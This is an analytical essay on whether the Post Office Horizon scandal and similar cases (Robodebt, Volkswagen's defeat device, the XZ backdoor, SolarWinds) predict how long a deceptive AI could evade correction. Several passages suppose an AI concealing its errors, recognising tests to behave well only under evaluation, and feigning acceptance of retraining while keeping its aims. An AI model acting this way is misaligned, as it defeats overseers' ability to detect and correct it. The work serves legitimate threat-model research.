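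| Illustrative case | Rate of discovery per year | Average time to discovery | Share found within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive fault | 0.10 | 10 years | 63% |
| Concealment, 0.001 chance of exposure per act | 0.15 | 6.7 years | 78% |
| Concealment, 0.0005 chance per act | 0.10 | 10 years | 63% |
| Concealment, 0.0001 chance per act | 0.06 | 16.7 years | 45% |

The last column counts against any strict lower bound. In the bottom row, where concealment works well, the average time is much longer than for the passive fault, but people still find 45 per cent of these AIs within ten years. The model is consistent with deceptive systems lasting longer on average, but not with every one of them lasting longer.

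The model's assumption that each act of concealment carries a separate risk of exposure favours the investigators. Repeated concealment is risky if the AI uses a different trick each time, but it might always use the same one, and investigators would then either have a way of spotting it or not. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they have a method which catches 1 per cent of the acts, and a nine-in-ten chance that they have no method at all. The average chance of exposure is still 0.001 per act, as in the second row, but the average time to discovery is 18.1 years instead of 6.7, because in nine cases out of ten the acts add nothing to the rate of discovery.

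The number of deceptive acts needed also depends on the fault. Hiding a single theft may take one false entry. Horizon's false shortfalls kept appearing in different branches, and each was visible to a subpostmaster who had just counted the cash. An AI trying to hide them would have had to deceive a new person each time, and that person would already have some evidence that the shortfall was false.

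Defenders of the fourth premise can answer that a capable AI would make this calculation too and conceal a fault only when the risk was low enough, so the ability to conceal faults could never hurt it. This is broadly right for an AI with perfect judgement, but a real one would have to estimate its chance of exposure without knowing all the methods that investigators had kept secret. It would also have to care about remaining uncorrected in the long run, since an AI that lies to pass an immediate test may leave evidence that exposes it later.

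The answer also assumes that overseers do not react to the system's ability to deceive. Nobody checks whether a payroll program is lying, but people who know that a system can lie may keep copies of its logs where it can't reach them, or test it without warning. They may also suspect it first when something goes wrong, even if it has never lied. These reactions raise h, the rate at which people find faults that nobody conceals, and may raise it enough to outweigh the effect of concealment.

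### What follows when people discover a deception

The model covers only discovery, but most of the delay in correcting Horizon's errors came later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a passive fault goes unnoticed for 1 year, people take 4 years to attribute it to the system, those in charge take 14 years to acknowledge it, and repair takes 1 year. The total is 20 years. A deceptive AI might hide its fault for 5 years, with attribution and repair taking as long as before. If proof of the deception cut acknowledgement to 2 years, the total would fall to 12 years. If the proof made no difference to acknowledgement, the total would rise to 24.

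So a lot depends on how people respond when they catch a system deceiving them. They may respond faster than they did to Horizon, partly because deception is harder to explain innocently. The duplicate entries from the Dalmellington bug could pass for a subpostmaster's own mistakes, but it is harder to blame a clerk for a log that the system rewrote after the complaint arrived.

Another reason is that people react more strongly to intentional harm, even when the damage is the same. Ames and Fiske (2013) ran a series of studies on this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes three of them. In one, participants read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Those who learned that he had invested badly on purpose, so that the staff would work harder for future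 profits, thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families than the other participants did, although the sum was identical.

In the other two studies, participants read about a town with a water shortage and watched a quick series of losses appear on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. They then estimated the total. Those who thought a drought was responsible came within about $100 of the right figure. Those who read that a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated by about $2,200. The bias persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate. In Ames and Fiske's analysis, the motivation to blame someone accounted for the whole effect.

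In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea with different materials, making their study a conceptual replication. They gave short stories to 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. In half of the stories a character hurt someone deliberately, and in the other half the character caused the same injury by accident. All three groups rated the deliberate harm as more severe.

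The judges and attorneys differed from the other participants only on accidents, which they rated as less harmful and punished less. Baez and colleagues conclude that legal expertise can weaken some biases. But since all three groups agreed about deliberate harm, the lawyers saw a bigger difference between accidental and deliberate harm than the other participants did. If courts treat software the same way, judges and attorneys, whose response matters most, may respond especially mildly to an unintentional bug.

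Studies with other aims have found similar differences. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants' average rating of the harm done was 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 in the control condition and 2.32 when the intentions were good. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants' average rating of how severely they would punish someone was 54.5 for hurting another person on purpose and 21.4 for doing so by accident. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), a close replication of earlier work, suggests that intent may matter a little less for wrongs that people find disgusting, but false accounts are hardly in that category.

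All these experiments concerned human wrongdoers, and people may not extend the same anger to a machine. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to find the company legally liable. That would slow acknowledgement. A manuscript of the paper, titled *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, attributes the difference to people's belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. If this is right, evidence that an AI had deceived people in pursuit of an aim might remove much of the difference.

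The finding is not secure. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the reverse in four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. It is a conference poster, so it deserves less weight, but one of the three researchers also led the earlier work. An experiment by Shank and DeSanti, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, suggests that information about the system affects these judgements. Participants judged seven real incidents, including one in which passport-photo software registered Asian people's open eyes as closed. Those who learned about the algorithm were more inclined to think that the AI had a mind, which in turn made them see its behaviour as more intentional and more wrong.

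The experiments closest to the case of a misaligned AI are in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They told 50 people about an AI that hacked into bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. In a second study, some participants read a version in which the user had ordered the hacking, and they blamed the user (86.7) more than the AI (47.4). Others read that the AI had chosen both the goal and the method because it wanted more influence over society. They gave the AI an average of 73.2, almost the same as the 73.7 it got when it chose only the method. People blamed the AI heavily when it chose the harmful method itself, whether or not it also wanted power.

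But blaming an AI is different from getting a company to admit fault. Carro and Lagnado also found that when a developer appeared in the story, people judged it to be an important cause and held the user, but not the AI, less responsible. This is encouraging because a developer can repair the system. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, is more worrying. In three studies, people who saw a human-like mind in an AI were more likely to blame it, and Joo warns that this could make AI a convenient scapegoat. A company could correct one fault quickly by retiring a rogue model, yet leave alone the complaints department that had ignored the victims for years.

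*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a paper about mock jurors, refers to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a failure takes too much of the responsibility for it. The subpostmasters, who were made scapegoats for Horizon's failures, fit this description well. If people had caught the system lying, operators in that position would have at least some protection, because there would be a second plausible culprit.

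The aftermath of the 2019 judgment is a warning against relying on proof alone. Fujitsu had admitted to the remote access by then, yet most of the convictions still stood four years later. The Irish Times (2024) observed that the story had been known for some years, but that the government announced a law quashing all the convictions only after an ITV drama, *Mr Bates vs the Post Office*, caused outrage. The announcement came about a week after the broadcast. The drama added little to the evidence, but it showed millions of people what the Post Office had done to its victims, and acknowledgement that had been moving slowly through the appeal courts became urgent. Proof of deception may help to produce that kind of anger, but in the Horizon case the anger came four years after the proof.

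### Who is harmed and who gains from denial

The fifth premise requires the AI's overseers to be in no better a position than Horizon's were. That position would be easy to improve on, because almost everything about it favoured delay. The people Horizon harmed ran small branches in different places, and the Economics Observatory's *Trust and technology* points out that the accusations against them rested on data they could not access or challenge. The Post Office often lost nothing from an error, because it could recover the false shortfall from the subpostmaster, and it stood to lose a great deal by admitting the error.

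net.wars, a column on technology, connects this with Ross Anderson's work on the economics of security. Anderson described a moral hazard in which organisations that do not bear the losses from fraud become lazy and careless about preventing it. The same applies to bugs. If the Post Office had been obliged to cover every shortfall it could not explain, its accountants would probably have been asking Fujitsu awkward questions by 2001.

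When software failed at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, its owner bore the loss. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for superintelligent AI, describes how a deployment mistake left dormant code active on one server. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the code began making irrational trades, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Horizon's fault was also passive, but it lasted twenty years, more than 200,000 times as long. Because Knight had lost its own money, nobody there had a reason to spend a decade blaming the losses on someone else's carelessness.

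The essay instead treats this case as evidence that human oversight is too slow for fast automated systems, because Knight's staff were watching their screens throughout and still couldn't work out what to switch off before the damage was done. That is a fair point, and it is compatible with a short correction time. Forty-five minutes was quick by almost any standard, but it was long enough to ruin Knight. Even a sound lower bound on correction time would leave open how much damage an AI could do before anyone stopped it.

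Misaligned AI could resemble either case. An AI agent that wastes its owner's money or breaks its owner's software harms someone who can see the records and has the authority to turn it off, so the fifth premise is false for that agent. An AI that wrongly rejects benefit claims harms people who mostly don't know each other and can't inspect the system, while each wrongful rejection saves its operator money. Public Law Project and McQuillan worry about systems of this second kind, and the premise is plausible for such systems even if the AI has no aims. A customer-service AI that ends conversations too early falls between the two. It annoys customers, who may leave, but the figures on the manager's dashboard improve for a while.

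Overseers may also know about a fault but be unable to repair it. Once engineers had written a fix for Horizon, they could send it to every branch, but a misaligned AI might resist correction, for instance by appearing to accept retraining while keeping its aims. The people who depend on it might also protect it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* illustrates this with the OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, major investors objected, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, but too many people had reasons to want him back. The essay predicts that an AI built into critical infrastructure would be hard to remove for the same reason, and that in the worst case shutting it down would be "no longer a live option".

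In that worst case the correction time is infinite, so the lower bound holds trivially. But dependence alone distinguishes AI from Horizon less than the essay's example suggests. Branches could not do their accounts without Horizon, and the Post Office still uses a version of it. In this respect, the AI's overseers seem to be in about the same position as Horizon's overseers were. Their position is worse only if the AI also works to make itself indispensable.

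The overseers of an AI are likely to have at least one advantage over subpostmasters, who could not rerun a day's transactions to see whether the same shortfall appeared. A developer can often restore an earlier version of a model, give it the same task a thousand times with small changes, and compare the results. Wiener thought physicists could recover from mistakes because they could repeat their experiments, and software gives investigators some of that freedom. A deceptive AI could make these tests less useful by recognising them and behaving well, but it would have to recognise them nearly every time.

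## How long other faulty public systems lasted

Horizon's twenty years would be a sensible benchmark if passive faults in public systems usually lasted about that long. If most last only a year or two, people may have chosen Horizon as an example because it lasted unusually long. Four other systems give a first comparison: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, Michigan's MiDAS and the algorithm that graded England's school-leavers in 2020.

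### Four systems and their dates

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her income averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 during her 13 fortnights on benefits. Officials decided that people who could not explain such a discrepancy owed the government money.

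Government lawyers warned of this flaw in late 2014, before the scheme began. They said averaging might be unlawful because the rules required officials to use actual fortnightly income. Officials then wrote a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and falsely promised no change in how they assessed income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made these findings, and the judge quoted them in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

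By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, the responsible minister used the media in a way that discouraged criticism, and officials kept using averaging even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected it. By November 2019 the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

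In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros (summarised in Frimpong 2026, *AI Debris*). The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

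The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked unemployment benefit claims for fraud. It went online on 1 October 2013, and the state shelved it in August 2015 amid mounting concerns, according to Gongwer, a Michigan government news service. Papers filed at the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) show that a claimant, Grant Bauserman, began a class action in September 2015. He and two others alleged that the state had used MiDAS against them without due process and had collected money unlawfully. The Michigan Supreme Court decided the case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), almost seven years after the state shelved the system.

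The algorithm used to set A-level grades in August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the usual exams, lasted only days. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it lowered nearly 40 per cent of grades and hit state schools hardest. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust", a word the Post Office often used for Horizon. After protests and legal threats, his government went back to the grades that teachers had given.

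| System | Start | First warning on record | Official acceptance | End | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | April 2015 (pilot) | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone | November 2019 | About 4½ years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | No clear date; 2019 at the latest | 2019 (audit); 2020 (parliamentary inquiry) | 2019 | About 6 years |
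| MiDAS | October 2013 | No clear date; before August 2015 | No clear date; the agency was still fighting the lawsuit in October 2021 | August 2015 | 22 months |
| A-level grading | August 2020 | July 2020 at the latest, from the House of Commons Education Committee | August 2020 | August 2020 | Days |

The dates of acceptance are the least certain, because a government can stop a practice without admitting that it was wrong. The starting dates also depend on what counts as the start. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the scheme from its pilot in April 2015, whereas the Federal Court dates it from July.

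Horizon's twenty years are counted up to a judgment, while the last column of the table counts up to withdrawal. It would be fairer to measure each case up to an authoritative public finding. By that measure, Robodebt took about eight years and the Dutch scandal about seven, both less than half as long as Horizon. Compensation takes longer. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second Robodebt settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million, and the last payments are due in July 2028.

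### Forty-three disputes

Four well-known scandals are a small and hand-picked sample. Pi and colleagues studied a larger one, starting with 87 candidates from the AI Incident Database (a public record of harms involving AI), two earlier academic studies and the news. They kept the cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them, which left 43. One researcher coded all 43 and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12, mainly because the first coder had lacked some of the evidence, and resolved these by looking for more.

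The set includes the Dutch and A-level cases but not Horizon, Robodebt or MiDAS. It also extends well beyond public administration, including cases on chatbots and copyright.

The Post Office looks fairly typical in how it defended its software. By a count of the researchers' table, institutions denied responsibility or played down the harm in 26 of the 43 cases, defended the algorithm as the right choice in 20, and avoided scrutiny in 16. Many did more than one of these. Air Canada blamed its chatbot for giving a customer wrong information about fares, and described the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, which had been giving out weight-loss tips. Other institutions tried to restrict who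 could challenge them, or promised changes and then put them off. In all these cases the owners defended the software, so it did not have to resist correction itself.

Horizon lasted unusually long compared with the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied. Thirteen of those began and ended in the same year, which they recorded as 0 years, and the median was two years. The longest has lasted more than 14 years and is still open.

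Disputes about who gets what lasted longer. The researchers grouped 15 cases under bias and allocation, including those about benefits, grades and medical care. In order, with a plus sign for disputes that are still open, they lasted:

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, **3+**, 3+, 5, 7, 7+, 8, 8+, 14+ years.

The median dispute has already lasted three years. Once the open disputes close, the median will be between three and five years, because the shortest finished dispute above it took five. Ten years passed between the founding of the subpostmasters' alliance and the Horizon judgment, and only one of the 43 disputes has so far lasted longer.

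These figures measure how long the dispute lasted, which can be more or less time than the fault lasted. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut home care hours for many disabled and elderly people in 2016. The state replaced it in 2019, but the litigation continued until 2023, so the dispute counts as seven years although the fault lasted about three. Apple spent two years in a dispute over a plan to scan users' photos for images of child abuse, then cancelled the feature before releasing it. Conversely, if a fault did harm for ten years before anyone complained, and its owner fixed it a month after the first complaint, the dispute could count as zero years.

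A 0 also doesn't always mean a quick repair. Three of the thirteen disputes ended with little or no change: a campaign against police facial recognition in Hyderabad, a hunger strike against the AI company Anthropic, and an open letter asking AI developers to pause. A fourth 0 seems to be a mistake, because it belongs to a dispute over McDonald's time-tracking software that began in 2014 and that the researchers' summary describes as ongoing. If we move that case to the long end of the allocation list, the middle case is still one that has been open for three years.

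### Why we hear about the slow ones

The longer a faulty system stays in use, the more people it harms and the more likely a journalist or judge is to take an interest. Long-lasting faults are therefore overrepresented among famous ones, an effect statisticians call length bias.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which people correct 90 after one year and 10 after twenty years. The average correction time is 2.9 years. Now suppose that a fault's chance of becoming a famous scandal is proportional to how long it lasts, so that a twenty-year fault is twenty times as likely to become famous as a one-year fault. The ten long faults then have a combined weight of 200, against 90 for all the short ones, and they supply 69 per cent of the scandals. The average correction time among the scandals is

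(90 × 1 + 200 × 20) / 290 = 14.1 years,

almost five times the true average. Someone who knew only the famous cases would conclude that twenty years was normal, although nine faults in ten lasted a single year.

Pi and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since they relied on public sources and therefore on the more prominent cases. Their set also omits faults that engineers fixed before any customer complained, because those faults produced no dispute to record. Including them would lower the typical correction time.

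But the missing faults also include ones that nobody has noticed yet, and some of these would raise the average. If we add ten faults that have already run unnoticed for 30 years to the invented hundred, the true average rises from 2.9 years to at least 5.4, while the list of scandals stays the same. We have no good way to estimate how many such faults exist, and the surviving records of public systems are little help, since the people who kept them did not know that anything was wrong.

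The first bias weakens the argument from Horizon more, because a lower bound has to hold in the quickest case as well as the slowest. The A-level algorithm did nothing to protect itself and lasted a few days. By the same reasoning, a misaligned AI would last at least a few days, which is too low a bound to be useful. A bound of twenty years requires the assumption that the AI's overseers would be no better placed to correct it than Horizon's were.

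Including the unnoticed faults doesn't make the lower bound hold, because the short-lived cases remain in the set. But the unnoticed faults matter a great deal for estimating how long a deceptive AI would usually last, because errors that an AI concealed well would be the kind of faults missing from the record.

### What separated days from years

The fastest corrections in Pi and colleagues' set resemble the A-level case. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital system allocated its first COVID-19 vaccines using an algorithm that left out frontline staff. The hospital's junior doctors protested, and within days Stanford apologised and went back to letting people decide. The researchers attribute this speed to harm that was immediate and traceable to a particular decision, and to the availability of an easy alternative. Publicity then added to the pressure.

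England's students received their grades at the same time and knew roughly what grades they had expected. Robodebt's victims got their letters separately, sometimes about income from years before, and each had to explain a discrepancy that the government had calculated. This made a common cause harder to see, as it was for the subpostmasters. Even after the harm became visible and drew public criticism in late 2016, Robodebt ran for almost three more years.

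It also mattered whether the victims could act together. Stanford's doctors were colleagues in one place, and a hospital in a pandemic could hardly ignore them. People who challenged Robodebt at the tribunal could win their own cases without stopping the scheme. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019, the same month the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The timing suggests that collective action helped but doesn't prove it. Protest by many people isn't always enough, however. Hundreds of Google and Amazon workers have protested since 2021 against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, but the contract prevents the companies from withdrawing their services.

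How hard each system was to withdraw probably explains much of the rest. English ministers already had a full set of teachers' grades to fall back on. Australian ministers had a budget package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, so dropping the scheme would have left a gap in the budget. Every month of delay also added to what the government would have to repay. A fault that lasts beyond its first few months may therefore become harder to admit, just as each new conviction gave the Post Office another reason to keep defending Horizon. This would produce the pattern in the invented example, with many quick corrections and a few very slow ones.

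Even after an institution agrees to fix a faulty system, the repair may take years. In the 14-year dispute over Idaho's care budgets, claimants sued in 2012 and the state agreed in 2017 to replace its formula. In March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt for its delays and appointed someone to supervise the work, which was still unfinished in 2026. Most of the delay in Idaho has therefore come after the agreement, whereas at the Post Office most of it came before anyone in charge would accept that there was a problem.

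If an AI hid its errors, its victims might not know that anything had gone wrong, so they would lack the advantage that England's students had. The AI would have less direct influence over how hard it would be to replace. A company that has kept an earlier version of a model can switch back in an afternoon, but a benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers may have no earlier system to return to.

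## Software faults and frauds that were hidden on purpose

People have often hidden faults on purpose, so there is some direct evidence on whether concealment makes a fault last longer. Engineers have written software to cheat official tests, and employees have falsified accounts to cover thefts. People also concealed faults in Horizon, but in these other cases they usually planned the concealment before anyone had complained.

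### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to a criminal complaint described by Automotive Fleet, they realised that it would not meet the stricter US limits due in 2007, and began work on software that could tell an official emissions test from ordinary driving. Regulators call this a defeat device. The first cars with the software went on sale in 2008. The Justice Department says the American scheme involved about 590,000 diesel vehicles.

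An official test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive without going anywhere. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds so that results from different cars are comparable. On a real road, traffic makes it almost impossible to follow that schedule for long. The software used this difference in four steps:

1. It kept track of how far the car had travelled since the engine started and how long that had taken.
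2. It compared those figures with stored profiles of the standard tests.
3. As long as the figures matched a profile, it ran the emissions controls in full.
4. When they stopped matching, it cut the controls back.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that on the road the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal standard. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, traces the opportunity to cheat to the way regulators tested cars. Regulators measured tailpipe emissions without examining how the car worked inside, and they ran the tests in a standard form that a manufacturer could prepare for.

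The EPA had been catching manufacturers that used defeat devices since the 1970s, but it relied on laboratory tests, which Volkswagen had designed the software to pass. The West Virginia University researchers who exposed the company were not looking for fraud. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. In 2013 they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in a state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

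The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested some of the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*).

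The engineers had also improved the cheat while it was in use. Some cars had been staying in test mode on ordinary roads, and the engineers suspected that this was wearing out parts. They added a check on whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which nobody needs to do when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen told customers that the update would improve their cars, but it also made the cheat harder to detect, so the fault was adversarial in the full sense.

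Volkswagen's longest delay, unlike Horizon's, came before anyone outside the company had noticed a problem. Outsiders took about five years to notice, but once researchers published their road tests, Volkswagen acknowledged the problem within sixteen months. The company was about as obstructive as the Post Office, but it had less power over the outcome because anyone could buy one of its cars and measure the exhaust, and the regulator could stop it from selling new ones.

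Other carmakers provide a rough comparison. After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The public was much less angry with these companies, partly because they had not hidden their devices and said that the law exempted them. European governments had had doubts about diesel emissions since 2011, but they tested this many cars only after a deliberate deception was exposed.

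The American regulator, the EPA, also changed its methods quickly. A week after accusing Volkswagen, it told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for defeat devices (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, told UC San Diego, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." Outsiders still find the devices hard to identify because they sit inside complicated code, and ICCT's *VW defeat devices* offers a seven-step method for finding suspicious behaviour by testing the vehicle instead.

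### A planted flaw and two accidental ones

Open-source software allows a closer comparison between planted and accidental faults, because its public history often shows when someone introduced a flaw. XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools included in many Linux systems. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project until its maintainer trusted them to publish new versions. Two of those versions contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first to late February 2024 and the second to 9 March.

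The attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test files. Another part was only in the packages that people downloaded, not in the public repository where a reviewer would normally look. But Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test system took about half a second longer than it should and used a lot of processing power. A tool that checks programs for memory errors was also giving warnings. At first he suspected that someone had compromised one Linux distributor's copy of XZ. On 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release, Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) reported that the problem was in XZ itself.

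Accidental flaws of similar importance have lasted much longer. Heartbleed, a mistake in the encryption software OpenSSL, first appeared in a release in March 2012, and its discoverers made it public in April 2014. Shellshock, a flaw in the command program Bash, dates from 1989, and Stéphane Chazelas found it in September 2014. Anyone could have read the source code in both cases.

Five weeks would be very quick for an accident. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and estimated that they lasted about four years on average, from about two in the browser Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant yearly rate of discovery produces. If the average is four years, the chance that an accidental vulnerability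 disappears within five weeks is

1 − e^(−(5/52)/4) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2 per cent.

But XZ is one case, and luck played a large part. A slightly faster backdoor might have escaped Freund's attention and reached far more computers. Most affected systems were running test versions of Linux, so the backdoor had little time to do harm. The five weeks also leave out the preparation. Jia Tan began deceiving the other developers more than two years before adding the backdoor, and the whole deception lasted slightly longer than Heartbleed.

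### Typical lifetimes

Larger collections of cases are less affected by luck, although they count different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been in the victim's network for 14 days when discovered, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got IT jobs inside companies. Criminals who want a quick payment lower the overall median, because those who lock a company's files and demand a ransom reveal themselves.

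*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of employees, managers and owners stealing from their own organisations in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted six months or less, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years. Only 11 per cent involved no concealment. Comparing how long those frauds lasted with the rest would test the effect of concealment more directly than any other evidence here, but ACFE's findings on concealment don't include that comparison.

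The best records of accidental faults come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When developers fix a kernel bug, they often note which earlier change caused it. Qu (2026) used these notes in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* to measure how long about 125,000 bugs lasted. The median was 0.7 years and the longest 20.7 years, and 13.5 per cent lasted more than five years.

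In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied only the kernel's recorded vulnerabilities and found a much longer median, 5.4 years. They counted each vulnerability once for every long-term kernel version that needed the fix, which gives extra weight to old flaws that had spread to many versions. Many of their starting dates are also approximate.

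| What the researchers counted | Usually hidden on purpose? | Time until detection or repair |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions (Kutscher) | Yes | Median 14 days |
| Espionage intrusions (Kutscher) | Yes | Median 122 days |
| Workplace frauds (ACFE) | Yes | Median 12 months |
| Linux kernel bugs (Qu) | No | Median 0.7 years |
| Vulnerabilities in 11 projects (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | No | Mean of about 4 years |
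| Linux kernel vulnerabilities, by version (Przymus and colleagues) | No | Median 5.4 years |

Neither comparing intruders with vulnerabilities nor comparing frauds with kernel bugs of all kinds fairly shows how concealment affects a fault's lifetime. The first comparison suggests that concealment makes it much shorter and the second somewhat longer, but the measurements start at different points. A fraud costs its victim money from the first theft, whereas a kernel bug may sit in the code for years before it affects anyone. Hardly anyone records when a bug first did harm, so the bug figures can't be converted into correction times.

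The figures show that hidden faults can be short-lived, while faults nobody hid can last for decades. One reason is that people look for the hidden ones. Companies pay auditors to look for thieves, and colleagues and customers notice odd behaviour. ACFE found that tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Frauds exposed by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those the organisation first heard about from the police.

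Many accidental bugs attract no such attention. Qu describes one in the kernel's networking code that gradually used up memory and went unfixed for 19 years. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, which apparently nobody had done before. Fixing a bug is seldom the hard part. Half of the kernel fixes that Przymus and colleagues examined added no more than four lines of code.

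### Deceptions that lasted

The attack on the software company SolarWinds lasted much longer than the median intrusion. Attackers entered the company's systems in 2019, and from March 2020 customers received updates containing malicious code. The code could wait up to two weeks before doing anything, and its network traffic imitated that of the genuine product. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates, including US government departments and technology companies with their own security teams.

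Even so, nobody traced the intrusions to the updates until December 2020, about nine months after the first updates went out. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, had noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The malicious code had stayed hidden, but the attackers had to use the access it gave them, and that left a trace.

Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted nearly as long as Horizon's. He paid investors with other investors' money and sent them statements of trades he had never made. He said he started in the early 1990s, but investigators suspected an earlier date. He confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion back. The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. It had opened investigations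 but never properly checked whether the trades had happened with an independent party such as a clearing house, which could have shown that he did not hold the shares.

Madoff's fraud shows that a deceiver can escape exposure for a long time. But his success depended on investigators accepting his records, as the courts accepted Horizon's. Several outsiders had noticed that his returns were implausible, so the longest delay came after people already suspected him.

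Like the records of failed public systems, these figures leave out undetected cases, and ACFE acknowledges that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measured. Suppose that 40 of every 100 frauds are never detected. If all 100 are ranked by how long they went undetected, with those 40 last, the median is roughly the 50th of the 60 detected frauds, or the 83rd percentile of the detected ones. In ACFE's data, a fraud at that percentile lasted between 25 and 36 months, more than twice the reported median. If more than half of all frauds are never detected, the median fraud is one of them.

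Undiscovered accidental bugs are also missing from the records, but the code repository usually shows when someone introduced them. Someone hiding a fault or fraud on purpose can destroy that evidence. Kutscher reports that intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Investigators who discover such an intrusion may be unable to find out how it began or everything the intruders did.

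### Whether better deceivers leave fewer traces

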